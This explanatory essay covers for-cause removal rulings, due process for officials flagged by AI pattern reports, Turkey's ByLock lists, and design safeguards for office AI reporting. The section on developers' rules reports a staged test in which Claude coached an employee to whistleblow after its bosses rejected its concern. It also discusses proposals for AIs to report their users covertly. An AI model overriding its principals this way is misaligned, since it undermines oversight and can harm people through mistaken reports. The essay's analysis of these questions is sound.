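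On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, and probably for the heads of many similar agencies, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The same day, it preserved the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*.

### Officials who can now go without a reason

Congress created dozens of agencies run by boards whose members the president could remove only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was one of them. President Trump removed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, and his administration argued that the restriction was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed, six to three.

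The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so the officials who use that power must answer to him and he must be able to remove them at will. The majority found that the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court therefore overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, its 1935 decision protecting the commission's members from removal at will.

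The ruling directly covers only that commission, but it weakens the legal position of other boards with similar powers. The Court left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. It also did not settle the status of "inferior officers," who work under the supervision of an agency's leaders. The Congressional Research Service says the decision may affect administrative law judges, who decide cases inside agencies, and job protection for ordinary civil servants. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, predicted "chaos" as lower courts try to answer these questions.

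After the ruling, a president who dislikes a commissioner's votes can remove her for that reason and no longer needs to search her mortgage papers. This reduces the incentive to misuse a flag, but it doesn't help the commissioner, who loses her post faster than before. Keller's position is unchanged, because the case concerned the president's power over federal officials, and city and state law protect her.

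### What the Court decided about Lisa Cook

Trump tried to remove Cook in August 2025 over the mortgage allegations made by the head of the housing agency. She sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office during the lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, the government's request to suspend that order. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined it.

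The government argued that no court could review the president's finding of cause. Roberts answered that Congress had allowed removal only "for cause," and that courts must be able to interpret those words. The government also argued that a judge could not keep Cook in office while she sued, and could at most award back pay later. Roberts rejected this because a president could then keep a governor out of office for years without a good reason.

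The two sides also disagreed about what counts as cause. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that the term covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, so private conduct before she took office could never count. The majority thought the government's test too lenient and hers too strict. The majority required a "substantial threshold," which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Roberts warned that otherwise any past misstep "could provide a ready pretext" for removal, and that governors would keep this in mind when voting.

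The threshold matters more when searches take little effort. Suppose a president's staff ran 200 independent checks on each of the seven governors, all of whom were honest, and each check had a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If any flag counted as cause, the president would almost certainly have grounds to remove at least one governor. If only flags for serious, job-related misconduct counted, and ten of the 200 checks looked for it, the chance would fall to about 50 percent. A high threshold helps, but an honest governor would still need a way to show that a flag was wrong.

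The Court decided the case on that narrower point. Cook had a fixed term and for-cause protection, and under the Court's older decisions an official with both must receive notice and a chance to respond before removal. Trump had posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" with a link to a news article, and sent a letter firing her five days later. The majority held that she was entitled to at least some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline. An exchange of documents could be enough, without a trial or a meeting with the president.

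The majority did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or even been careless, and the court record did not include the mortgage documents. The majority also did not fully define "cause", and it noted that Trump could try again to remove her with proper notice.

### The four dissenters

Justice Thomas would have let the removal stand. In his view, Congress had given governors the weakest form of protection, which required only some cause for removal. He thought an apparent financial fraud easily qualified for someone who regulates banks. He also argued that courts must presume the president's stated reasons are valid, and that the Constitution lets the president remove governors at will. If courts applied his presumption to a removal based on a flag, the official would start at a disadvantage even when the president had been her public opponent. Roberts instead quoted an earlier ruling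 that judges should defer but need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free."

Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Court had held up the lawsuit for nine months and then answered too many hard questions on a thin record. He would have ruled for the government on the two points the district judge had decided. He thought the judge was wrong to hold that only conduct in office could be cause for removal and that Cook had a constitutional property right in her post.

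The judge's order barred Cook's removal on the "grounds" in Trump's letter, which were the mortgage allegations. Justice Barrett thought this would block a second attempt to remove Cook on those grounds, however fair the procedure. The majority read the order as blocking only the removal announced in that letter. Barrett also saw a serious tension between the two rulings issued that day, one announcing a general rule and the other an exception to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is for now the only exception.

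### The second attempt to remove her

On August 5, White House aide Dan Scavino sent Cook a formal notice and gave her until August 26 to respond. He asserted a "distinct nexus" between care in financial matters and a governor's duties, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026). That wording closely follows the Court's test. Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves ahead with effort to fire Fed governor* (2026) reports that the allegations were largely the old ones.

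Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, had already answered some of them in November 2025. He wrote that it was accurate to call the Michigan house her main home because she had mostly lived there since buying it in 2005. He also wrote that one of the records calling the Georgia condominium a vacation home was an application to the same lender two months earlier. An investigator could check both claims against documents. The Arizona Daily Star's *Cook denies wrongdoing, fights removal from Federal Reserve bank* reports that Lowell also said, in her formal reply to the White House, that members of Trump's cabinet "did the same thing."

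In a memorandum dated October 7, Trump appointed a committee to hear the allegations, made up of his economic policy adviser, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the director of the Office of Government Ethics, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κλιμακώνει τις προσπάθειες για να διώξει από τη Fed*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The committee must issue written findings of fact and legal conclusions and recommend whether there is cause. Lowell has since said that Cook has "no legal obligation" to appear and won't take part without changes, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

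On paper, Cook has now received an explanation, a way to respond and a deadline. The majority did not require a neutral decision-maker, so an official may get all three from someone who has already made up his mind. The procedure can still help the official, because it forces the government to commit to a written account that a court can later test. A judge whom the president can't remove would then see the documents and the comparison with the cabinet.

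### Notice when the charge is a pattern report

The charge against Cook rests on a few loan documents, which she can read in an hour. Keller would have to respond to a ratio based on hundreds of decisions, possibly without knowing how the AI calculated it.

If an official can be fired only for cause, the most relevant Supreme Court ruling is Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill (1985), which concerned a school security guard dismissed for failing to disclose a criminal conviction. The Court held that employees with for-cause protection must get notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence and a chance to tell their side before they lose the job. They can have a fuller hearing afterwards.

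Brandt could claim to meet that standard by telling Keller only that she refused 60 of 100 traders from one community and 45 of the other 200. But Keller can't answer that allegation properly without more information.

| What the notice would include | What Keller could do with it |
|---|---|
| Her 300 decisions, with the type of stall and the ground for each refusal | Show that 80 of the community's applications were for late-night stalls, and find altered entries |
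| The rule, the groups compared, the threshold and the date someone set them | Show that the rule was written to fit her record |
| The number of other checks run on her, and their results | Show that one flag in 200 checks is weak evidence |
| The same figures for the other eleven officials | Show that they refuse late-night stalls equally often |
| What happened to other officials with the same flag | Show that Brandt spared them |
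| The original report, with the instructions and questions that produced it | Find edits, loaded questions and repeated attempts |

The row on colleagues' refusal rates helps show whether the flag is right, and the row on how they were treated helps show whether Brandt singled Keller out. If Keller did discriminate, only the second comparison can help her.

Keller would also need time and usable data. Scavino gave Cook three weeks. At 20 minutes a file, Keller would need 100 hours to read her own 300 cases, and another 1,100 hours to read her colleagues' files if each colleague had also decided 300. With a spreadsheet listing the type of stall and the outcome for each case, she could make the main comparison in an afternoon.

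A case about simpler scoring supports her claim to the data. When deciding which teachers to keep, the Houston school district used scores that a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The company treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The case also showed that correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, so the district could not simply fix an error for the person who found it. Any comparison with colleagues can have this problem. The parties settled, and the decision does not bind other courts.

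The city could reasonably object that the files contain private information about traders, that the other eleven officials haven't agreed to let Keller study their work, and that publishing an exact threshold would help a dishonest official stay just below it. The city could meet the privacy objection by replacing names with codes. The threshold is harder to protect, but the city could disclose it to Keller's lawyer or to an independent examiner under an order of secrecy. If it can't disclose the basis of a flag to anyone on her side, it should have to prove the misconduct without the flag.

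### Showing that others did the same

American law has several tests for unequal treatment or a hidden motive, but none was designed for Keller's situation. The most demanding comes from United States v. Armstrong (1996), which concerned criminal prosecutions.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Christopher Armstrong and others with crack cocaine offenses. The defendants, who were black, argued that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race, and asked to see the government's records. Their evidence included a study of the 24 similar cases that the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991, all of which had black defendants. The Supreme Court refused the request because the defendants had not identified people of other races whom the government could have prosecuted for the same offenses but did not. It presumed that prosecutors had acted properly unless there was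 clear evidence that they hadn't.

Prosecutors would otherwise have to open their files to anyone who alleged bias, which might expose their strategy and delay trials. But the rule is nearly circular, because a court won't make the government produce its records until the defendant has evidence about people it chose not to prosecute. In Cook's dispute, reporters could find comparable cases in public mortgage records. An office AI's flags would normally be confidential, so Keller might never learn that three colleagues had the same flag.

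Armstrong also would not apply to a dismissal without a prosecution, although Thomas cited it in Cook's case to support his presumption in the president's favor. A public employee can't easily rely instead on a claim that her employer treated her worse than colleagues for no good reason. In Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture (2008), the Supreme Court rejected such claims when the employee does not allege discrimination against a group. The majority feared that allowing them would turn every workplace grievance into a constitutional case. Brandt's feud with Keller over the posters is largely a workplace grievance of this kind.

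### A biased request behind a neutral decision

Someone other than Brandt might make the final decision. Suppose he asks the AI for evidence against Keller and sends the report to the city's personnel director, who has never heard of the posters and dismisses Keller in good faith. Neither the director nor the software has a bad motive.

Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011) deals with a similar chain of people. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an Army reservist, and his supervisors resented his military duties. One of them accused him of breaking a workplace rule. A senior personnel officer relied on the accusation, looked through his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if:

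1. a supervisor acts out of hostility to the employee's military service;
2. the supervisor intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar penalty; and
3. the act is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning that the connection is reasonably direct.

By the same reasoning, Brandt's motive should still count even if the accusation passes through software. His request would be the biased act, and the report would be how it reached the director. Even if the director investigated, the city could still be liable if she relied on the biased report without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

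This works better against a false flag than a true one. If the director phones the traders, reads the files and finds enough independent evidence that Keller discriminated, the city can argue that its reason no longer depends on Brandt. Keller would reply that nobody would have looked without Brandt's request. The three-step test does not clearly settle who is right.

The larger difficulty is that a claim like Staub's requires a motive the law forbids. Staub relied on a statute protecting members of the armed forces, and courts have applied similar reasoning to discrimination based on race or sex. The Constitution also generally protects public employees from dismissal for supporting the wrong party, except in posts where party loyalty is a proper requirement. But Keller refused an order as part of her job and didn't put up the posters herself. Under Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the constitutional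 right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. She might have a claim under state law, or she might have no claim at all.

### When the government has to supply the comparison

Federal whistleblowers have a more favorable test. Suppose Keller worked for a federal agency and had reported Brandt's order about the permits. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, she would first have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. She could show this by proving that the person who dismissed her knew of the report and acted soon afterwards. The agency would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

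In Carr v. Social Security Administration (1999), a federal appeals court listed three factors for judging whether an agency has done so:

- the strength of its evidence for the dismissal;
- the strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved; and
- how it treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

An office AI could make the agency's evidence look stronger, because a search can find a genuine breach after Brandt has decided to retaliate. Comparing Keller with similar employees limits that advantage. If the same software found the same breach in three colleagues who kept their jobs, a true flag on Keller would not prove that the agency would have dismissed her anyway. The same appeals court held in Whitmore v. Department of Labor (2012) that an agency with relevant evidence about similar employees must produce it or risk losing, which nearly reverses the burden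 in Armstrong.

The Carr test would deal well with selective forwarding, but it covers few of the likely targets. The act protects most federal employees who report wrongdoing or refuse an order that would require them to break the law. It does not cover city officials, most intelligence staff or senior political appointees in policy posts. It also does not protect a federal official whom the president dislikes for her party or her decisions, unless she has reported wrongdoing or done something else the act protects.

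The Merit Systems Protection Board hears many of these disputes. In 2025 Trump removed board member Cathy Harris, and the Supreme Court let the removal take effect while she sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. After Slaughter, the president can probably remove the board's members at will. Even a federal employee with a strong case could therefore be challenging an administration's flag before people whom the same administration can dismiss. The employee can then appeal to a federal appeals court, where the judges have life tenure.

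### Why judges' rulings are mostly off limits

Under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980, anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but the chief judge who receives it can dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A losing party who thinks a judge misread the law must appeal instead. This ground for dismissal does not cover a complaint that a judge took a bribe or based a ruling on ethnic prejudice, because such a complaint is about improper motive as well as the result.

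Suppose a court's AI system reports that a judge rejects 80 percent of discrimination claims while colleagues reject 50 percent. A chief judge would have good reason to dismiss a complaint based only on those rates, since it amounts to a claim that many of the rulings were wrong. The complaint could go ahead if the system also found that the judge had ruled for companies in which he secretly owned shares.

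Some patterns of conduct can be grounds for a complaint even when a single instance is not. The judiciary's rules generally exclude a complaint about one late decision but allow one about habitual delay in a significant number of unrelated cases, which an AI system could easily measure. In 2008 a committee of the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, considered a complaint that Judge Manuel Real had repeatedly failed to give reasons for his rulings when the law required them. The committee accepted that a pattern of deliberately ignoring the law could be misconduct, but it required clear and convincing evidence that the judge had acted willfully, because a lower standard would endanger judicial independence.

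Prejudice may be visible only across many rulings, and an appeals court normally reviews one at a time. A careful report comparing nearly identical cases might therefore be the best evidence available, but a chief judge could still dismiss it under the merits rule. The rule is easier to defend when someone hostile may control the software, because almost any judge would be an outlier in at least one category if the software searched enough of them. Even if a complaint succeeds, the other judges can only reprimand a life-tenured colleague or temporarily stop assigning him new cases. Only Congress can remove him, by impeachment.

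Immigration judges have neither life tenure nor the protection of this act, and their agency's guidance treats unusual outcomes as a reason to investigate. A pattern report could therefore get an immigration judge fired, while a complaint against a federal district judge based on the same report could be dismissed.

### ByLock and the people wrongly listed

Turkey's use of data from the messaging app ByLock shows what can happen when officials can't examine the evidence behind a list. The government regarded the app as a secret tool of the Gülen movement. Its intelligence agency obtained data from the app's server and helped turn it into lists of users. Making the lists involved matching records, and nobody has shown that AI produced them. Under the military's FETÖ-Meter, using or downloading ByLock was enough on its own for mandatory dismissal.

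Judges were among the first targets of the purge. The council that oversees them suspended 2,745 on the day after the coup attempt began, and Turkey eventually dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. ByLock records became important evidence in many later proceedings, but they can't always explain the original decision. In Alparslan Altan v. Turkey (2019), the government cited ByLock messages to defend the detention of a Constitutional Court judge. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this justification because the authorities had obtained the messages long after they first detained him.

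Some people listed as ByLock users had never used the app. In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara announced that other applications had redirected 11,480 people to ByLock's servers without their knowledge, more than one in ten of the roughly 100,000 people on the lists. Computer experts working with defense lawyers had helped uncover the error by studying the connection records. A person who saw only the word "user" beside their name could deny it, but the denial would not distinguish them from someone who was guilty.

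Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, lost his job by emergency decree in 2016. A court then sentenced him to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organization. The decisive evidence was his alleged use of ByLock. The court also cited an account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, all of which were legal at the time.

In Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye (2023), the European court found three violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. By 11 votes to six, it held that Turkish judges had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of the crime, without properly establishing what Yalçınkaya knew and intended. By 16 votes to one, it found his trial unfair because the Turkish courts had not given him the raw data about him, had not adequately explained why they withheld it, and had not answered his request for an independent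 examination. It also held unanimously that the Turkish courts had violated his freedom of association by using his union membership against him.

The judges accepted that a state may have good reasons to withhold some material, and they did not declare the ByLock data false. But when a state withholds material, the defendant must have other safeguards that let him challenge the evidence effectively. For Keller, that would mean a chance to have someone independent test the AI's data and method. This is more specific than the "some explanation" that the American court required for Cook.

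But the case concerned a criminal conviction, and people facing dismissal normally have weaker procedural rights. Pişkin v. Turkey (2020) is closer to a purge. A public development agency dismissed an employee under an emergency decree for alleged links to a terrorist organization, and the Turkish courts upheld the decision without seriously examining the grounds. The European court found a violation there too, because courts must review an employer's suspicion rather than merely accept it.

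These rulings depend on national courts to carry them out. In September 2024 a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence.

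## Rules and designs meant to prevent the misuse, and their costs

Courts usually act after an official has lost her post over a flag, and Yalçınkaya's second conviction shows that even a clear ruling may not repair the damage. A city can act earlier by deciding what its office AI may look for, whom it reports to and which requests it refuses. Each of these rules has drawbacks, and some work against each other.

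### Four things the AI could do with what it finds

The city first has to decide whether the AI should report at all. If the AI notices something wrong while drafting permits, either in Keller's refusals or in Brandt's instructions about her, it could report it to an outside body such as a state regulator, or only through the city's internal channels. It could also record its findings in a log for an auditor to read later, or refuse to continue the suspect task and tell nobody else.

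| | If Brandt is honest | If Brandt is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| **Report outside** | He can't explain the late-night stalls before strangers open a case | The report can reach someone he doesn't control |
| **Report inside only** | He can check the files and correct the problem within days | He may receive the warning himself, and can bury it or use it |
| **Log for later audit** | Any misconduct continues until the auditor reads the log | The evidence survives if he can't delete it and the auditor is independent |
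| **Refuse to take part** | A proper inquiry may stall | He gets no help from the AI, but nobody learns that he asked |

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for internal reporting by AIs at AI companies. As AI systems take over more of the work, employees may no longer see enough of it to notice misconduct. Telling the AI's own user doesn't help if the user is the culprit. In the post's main example, an AI agent finds that an outside account can access the company's unreleased models. It traces the change that allowed this to its own user and reports him through the internal channel without telling him.

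The post also recommends that the AI look for innocent explanations first. If someone removes three cases from a safety test and calls them unreliable, the AI should check who approved the change and whether better tests replaced them. If the change turns out to be legitimate, the AI should file nothing. An office AI that worked this way would look up the type of stall before reporting Keller.

The argument applies less well to a city office. A company's security team usually wants to hear about a theft, but whoever receives a report on Keller may be the person she has offended. The post warns that people could sabotage the channels, plant evidence or use reports to damage colleagues' careers. It recommends acting on AI reports as little as possible until their reliability is clearer.

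Unreliable reports do more harm when they leave the organization. Suppose 1,000 offices each have an AI, and ten of the office heads are corrupt. If the AIs report nine of those ten to a regulator, along with 2 percent of the 990 honest heads, the regulator receives about 29 reports, of which fewer than a third are true. The other 20 send confidential files to outsiders without exposing any corruption.

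Slavkovik and colleagues try to combine internal and external reporting by ranking the recipients, with compliance staff first, then an auditor, then a regulator. A report normally goes to the first recipient. It can skip that recipient if the matter is urgent, and it moves to the next one if the first fails to act within a set time. The system replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym, keeps the real identity in a vault, and logs every access to the vault. If Brandt is the first recipient, however, he gets an early warning and might meet the deadline by opening an inquiry and closing it again. The city could avoid this by choosing a first recipient whom he does not supervise.

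Their definition of whistleblowing also excludes the flag on Keller. To prevent "random snitching", it covers only reports about the organization that makes or deploys the AI. A report about a user needs a separate justification, as an exception to confidentiality. An AI could therefore use the protected channel to report that the office had ordered a search of one disfavored official, but not to report Keller for her refusals. This limit would deny Brandt the kind of flag he wants, but it would also leave the traders without a warning if Keller did discriminate.

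### What the developers' rules allow

A city that buys an AI system also gets the rules its developer trained it to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to all but rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic accepts that a conscientious professional might act differently. But it thinks Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still object or decline to help.

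This fits a more general principle in the document, where Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard when Claude acts on its own judgment than when it follows an instruction. Anthropic compares this to a financial advisor, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than at the client's request. Anthropic adds that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defense against misuse.

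Anthropic applied a similar standard to the staged test in which Claude coached an employee on whistleblowing after Claude's bosses had rejected its concern. The company called this "clear misaligned behaviour", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that this was AI out of control, even if the motives were ethical.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. The company published a new edition on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice. He welcomed a new section that asks the model to support human oversight and to flag evidence that someone or something has compromised it. Such a flag helps only if it reaches someone other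 than the person responsible for the compromise.

Another addition bars the model from delegating an act it is forbidden to do itself. That seems to rule out coaching an employee to send a report that the model may not send. Under the new edition, the model must also treat its side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. This addresses accidents like the invented homicide tip to Philadelphia's police.

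Under both companies' rules, an AI's reporting depends largely on authorization, which a city can give by telling the AI what to report and to whom. Whoever writes those instructions then controls the reporting. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application, then those of the user. If the city's technology department acts as the developer and Brandt is only a user, he can't override a rule against targeted searches, but he can delete the rule if he is able to edit the developer's instructions. The city should therefore care more about who has permission to change the rule than about its wording.

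The companies' highest rules offer Brandt's targets little extra protection, because those rules mainly address abuses far larger than the dismissal of one permit official. OpenAI forbids using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately, because such efforts have always needed many people to cooperate.

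The rules may also not fully apply to the system a city buys. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* covers the company's mainline, general-access models, but some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

For an office like Keller's, the most defensible choice is an authorized channel to someone outside Brandt's command, with a log he can't alter. The AI should refuse only requests that appear to target one person without a reason. Reporting to outsiders on the AI's own initiative could work even if Brandt controlled all these safeguards. But staged tests show that AI models' reporting varies with the wording of their instructions, so Brandt might be able to steer those reports too.

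### Fixing the rule and the sample in advance

The city can stop Brandt from designing a rule around Keller's record by fixing the criteria before anyone sees the results. It could publish the full rule or only a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single letter. An investigator who later receives the rule from the city can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has changed the rule.

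Brandt could defeat this if he already knows the officials' records when he writes the rule, so the rule should apply only to decisions made after its date. He could also fix 200 rules in advance and wait for one of them to flag Keller. The city would have to limit each check to a false-alarm rate of 0.025 percent to keep an honest official's chance of being flagged at about 5 percent across 200 independent checks. Checks that strict would miss many real abusers, so a few well-chosen rules are better. Even with fewer rules, a dishonest official who learns the threshold can stay just below it, and a new kind of abuse may go unnoticed until the city revises the rules.

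Brandt could still apply a fixed rule only to Keller. The city can prevent that by having the AI examine all twelve permit officials, or a random sample of them. Examining everyone provides the base rate and leaves Brandt no choice of target, but it puts eleven other people under surveillance. Examining a random sample of three each year is less intrusive, and a real abuser would have about a 58 percent chance of being examined over three years.

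Brandt could cheat in a random draw by repeating it in private and keeping the list he likes. A single draw of three names has a 25 percent chance of including Keller, but ten draws give him a 94 percent chance of getting at least one list with her name on it. The city could prevent this by numbering the officials in advance and using the next public lottery result to choose among them.

Neither method should stop the city from following up on a specific complaint. If a trader accuses Keller of taking a bribe, an investigator can't wait for her name to come up. The AI could examine her at once and run the same search on the officials she is compared with, so that any report on her arrives with theirs. That makes a false or spiteful complaint less useful to Brandt, but a complaint about one official can then expose several others.

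### Recording who asked

A record of every request's author, exact wording, time and stated reason would show whether Brandt started with a person's name or with a rule. It would also expose loaded questions and repeated attempts to get the same answer with different wording. Pulte's agency could use such a record to settle part of the argument over the mortgage referrals.

Brandt can still ask an aide to make the request, much as the Johnson White House had the FBI address its replies to a junior staffer. He might also copy Keller's files into another AI system the city does not monitor. The city can make copying harder by limiting who may export files and logging every export, but it can't stop him from photographing a screen.

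The record also needs protection from Brandt himself. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If he changes the request he made on March 3, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. He could hide the change by recomputing the fingerprints in every later entry, so the city has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the state auditor, each day. If Brandt then rewrites earlier entries, the log's fingerprint for that day will no longer match the auditor's copy.

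The log proves only that nobody changed an entry after it was recorded. It can't show whether a clerk typed the wrong stall type or whether Brandt made a search outside the system. If the AI writes its own entries, they may be wrong from the start, so separate software should record what the AI receives and sends.

A permanent list of every official anyone has ever searched for would be valuable to a blackmailer, and one false suspicion could keep harming Keller for years. To reduce these risks, the city can keep the text of the entries in the office and give the auditor only the fingerprints. It can also delete old text on a published schedule, so that an unscheduled deletion would be easy to notice.

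### Rival recipients and public totals

Brandt can't hold back reports on his friends if the AI sends every report at the same moment to several recipients who don't answer to him or to each other. The city might choose its inspector general, the state auditor and a council committee that the opposition chairs. Each would receive the same text, so they could also spot an edited copy by comparing it with their own.

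Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 40 percent chance of burying a report on an ally and a 10 percent chance of leaking any report. Going from one recipient to three who act independently lowers the chance that a report on an ally is buried by everyone who receives it from 40 percent to about 6 percent, but raises the chance that at least one recipient leaks it from 10 percent to 27 percent.

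The benefit depends on the recipients being rivals. If the mayor appoints all three, they may all bury the same reports, and the chance that a report is buried could stay close to 40 percent. The risk of a leak would still rise, because three offices, even loyal ones, have more staff who might talk than one does. A controller could appear to accept this safeguard by adding recipients he already controls, and gain more ways to leak a flag on Keller.

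Publishing totals carries less risk to individuals. The city could release how many officials the AI examined and flagged in each group, and what happened to those it flagged. The mayor's chief of staff could then no longer pretend that no count exists, and it would be harder for him to stay silent than when others were unsure whether there was one.

Campaigners have asked AI companies for something similar about complaints from their human employees. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative wants companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and how the reports are resolved. The article also points out a conflict of interest at OpenAI, whose channels run through the same legal team that would respond on the company's behalf. A city would have the same problem if the mayor's lawyers screened flags on the mayor's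 appointees.

Totals can mislead if the AI uses different instructions in different departments, so the city should publish those differences too. In a small office, a total can also identify a person. If the city announces one flag among its twelve permit officials, Keller's colleagues will start guessing who it was. The city could combine small offices into larger groups, but a group that includes every department would hide the comparison between departments that matters to her.

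### Giving the official the report

If Keller receives the report and the results for comparable colleagues, she can correct errors such as a missing stall type and show that Brandt spared three colleagues. Courts require only part of this disclosure in most dismissals, but a city can promise more.

Anthropic's usage policy already includes a limited rule of this kind for its customers. When Claude makes recommendations about someone's health or finances, a qualified person must be able to review them, and the person concerned must know that AI was involved, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. Losing a job affects a person's finances, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a misconduct flag. Even if it does, knowing that AI was involved would not tell Keller how the system treated her colleagues.

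Early disclosure can help a guilty official. If Keller takes bribes, she could learn from the report which messages to delete and which traders to pressure. The inspector general could copy the relevant files before notifying Keller, and could delay the notice for a fixed period after showing an independent reviewer that evidence is at risk. Brandt could abuse that exception by claiming a risk in every case, so the reviewer should be someone he can't appoint.

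The safeguard also comes too late if a hostile leak has already ended Keller's career.

### Refusing to search for one name

The AI could decline to search the records of a named official unless the person asking gives grounds for the search. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose 1,000 department heads each ask for everything questionable in one employee's files, 900 because they have a complaint to investigate and 100 because they have a grudge.

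Refusing all 1,000 requests would block 900 proper inquiries, and complying with all of them would help with 100 abuses. The AI could instead ask for the complaint behind each request and search only for evidence of what the complaint alleges. People making proper requests would lose a few minutes. The others would have to give up or invent a reason, which would remain in the log as evidence of pretext.

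The AI usually can't tell whether the reason is true. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes act on false claims, and argues that part of the responsibility then shifts to the person who made them. This assigns blame fairly, but it does not give Keller her job back. The AI could ask for the complaint's number and check it against the inspector general's register, so that Brandt would need to have a false complaint on record as well as give a false reason.

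Brandt could also request information about Keller without naming her. A request for "officials hired in March 2019 who handle the East Market" may match only her. The software can reject requests that match fewer than five people. But Brandt could ask for the refusal totals of all twelve officials, then for those of the other eleven, and subtract. To stop that, the software would have to compare each request with his earlier ones. Anthropic suggests thinking in terms of policies partly to address people who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

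The refusal does the most harm in an emergency. If an official is about to destroy records or approve a dangerous building, an investigator may need a search within minutes. An override would help her, provided that it alerts the state auditor each time and the city publishes how often managers use it. Otherwise Brandt could use it secretly, which would make the safeguard pointless.

### Information escrow and deliberate noise

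Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows in 2012, partly for people who hesitate to be the first to accuse someone. A victim of sexual harassment, for example, gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary. The intermediary keeps it sealed and forwards it only if an agreed number of other people complain about the same person, so she knows she will not be the only accuser.

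An office AI doesn't need an escrow to spare it from complaining first, but an escrow could still hold its flags until an independent source supports them. Suppose a city has 200 officials, ten of whom abuse their powers. The AI flags six of the ten abusers and ten of the 190 honest officials, so only 38 percent of its flags are right. Traders complain about five of the abusers and eight of the honest officials. If flags and complaints are independent within each group, and the escrow releases a flag only when a trader has complained about the same official, it releases on average three flags on abusers and 0.4 on honest officials. Almost nine in ten of the released flags are right, but the city misses an average of seven of the ten abusers.

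The chief of staff also can't access the sealed flags, so he can't use them as threats or give them to a reporter. But whoever runs the escrow can, and may become the most tempting target for capture in the city. Brandt could defeat the matching by persuading a friendly trader to complain about Keller. The matching would also fail if the AI and the trader relied on the same false record, because the second report would add no independent evidence.

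In a model published in 2019, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied the related problem of a wrongdoer who threatens the people who might report him. They found that an investigator can get more information by responding less predictably to reports.

Suppose an inspector general investigates a department whenever its clerk reports its head, and never otherwise. The head, Brandt, tells his clerk that he will fire her if an inquiry begins. A report raises her risk of being fired from zero to 100 percent, so she stays silent. Now suppose the inspector general investigates after half of all reports, and also investigates a tenth of the departments that nobody has reported. Under the same threat, a report raises the clerk's risk from 10 to 50 percent. To carry out his threat, Brandt would also sometimes have to fire a clerk who had kept quiet, losing a useful employee.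 But the inspector general would ignore half of the reports and investigate some honest departments.

Noise can also keep survey answers private. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested this with workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by automatically recording a random share of responses as complaints. A manager who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had made it. After correcting for the added complaints, the researchers found that almost 6 percent of workers reported physical harassment, compared with 1.5 percent under direct questioning.

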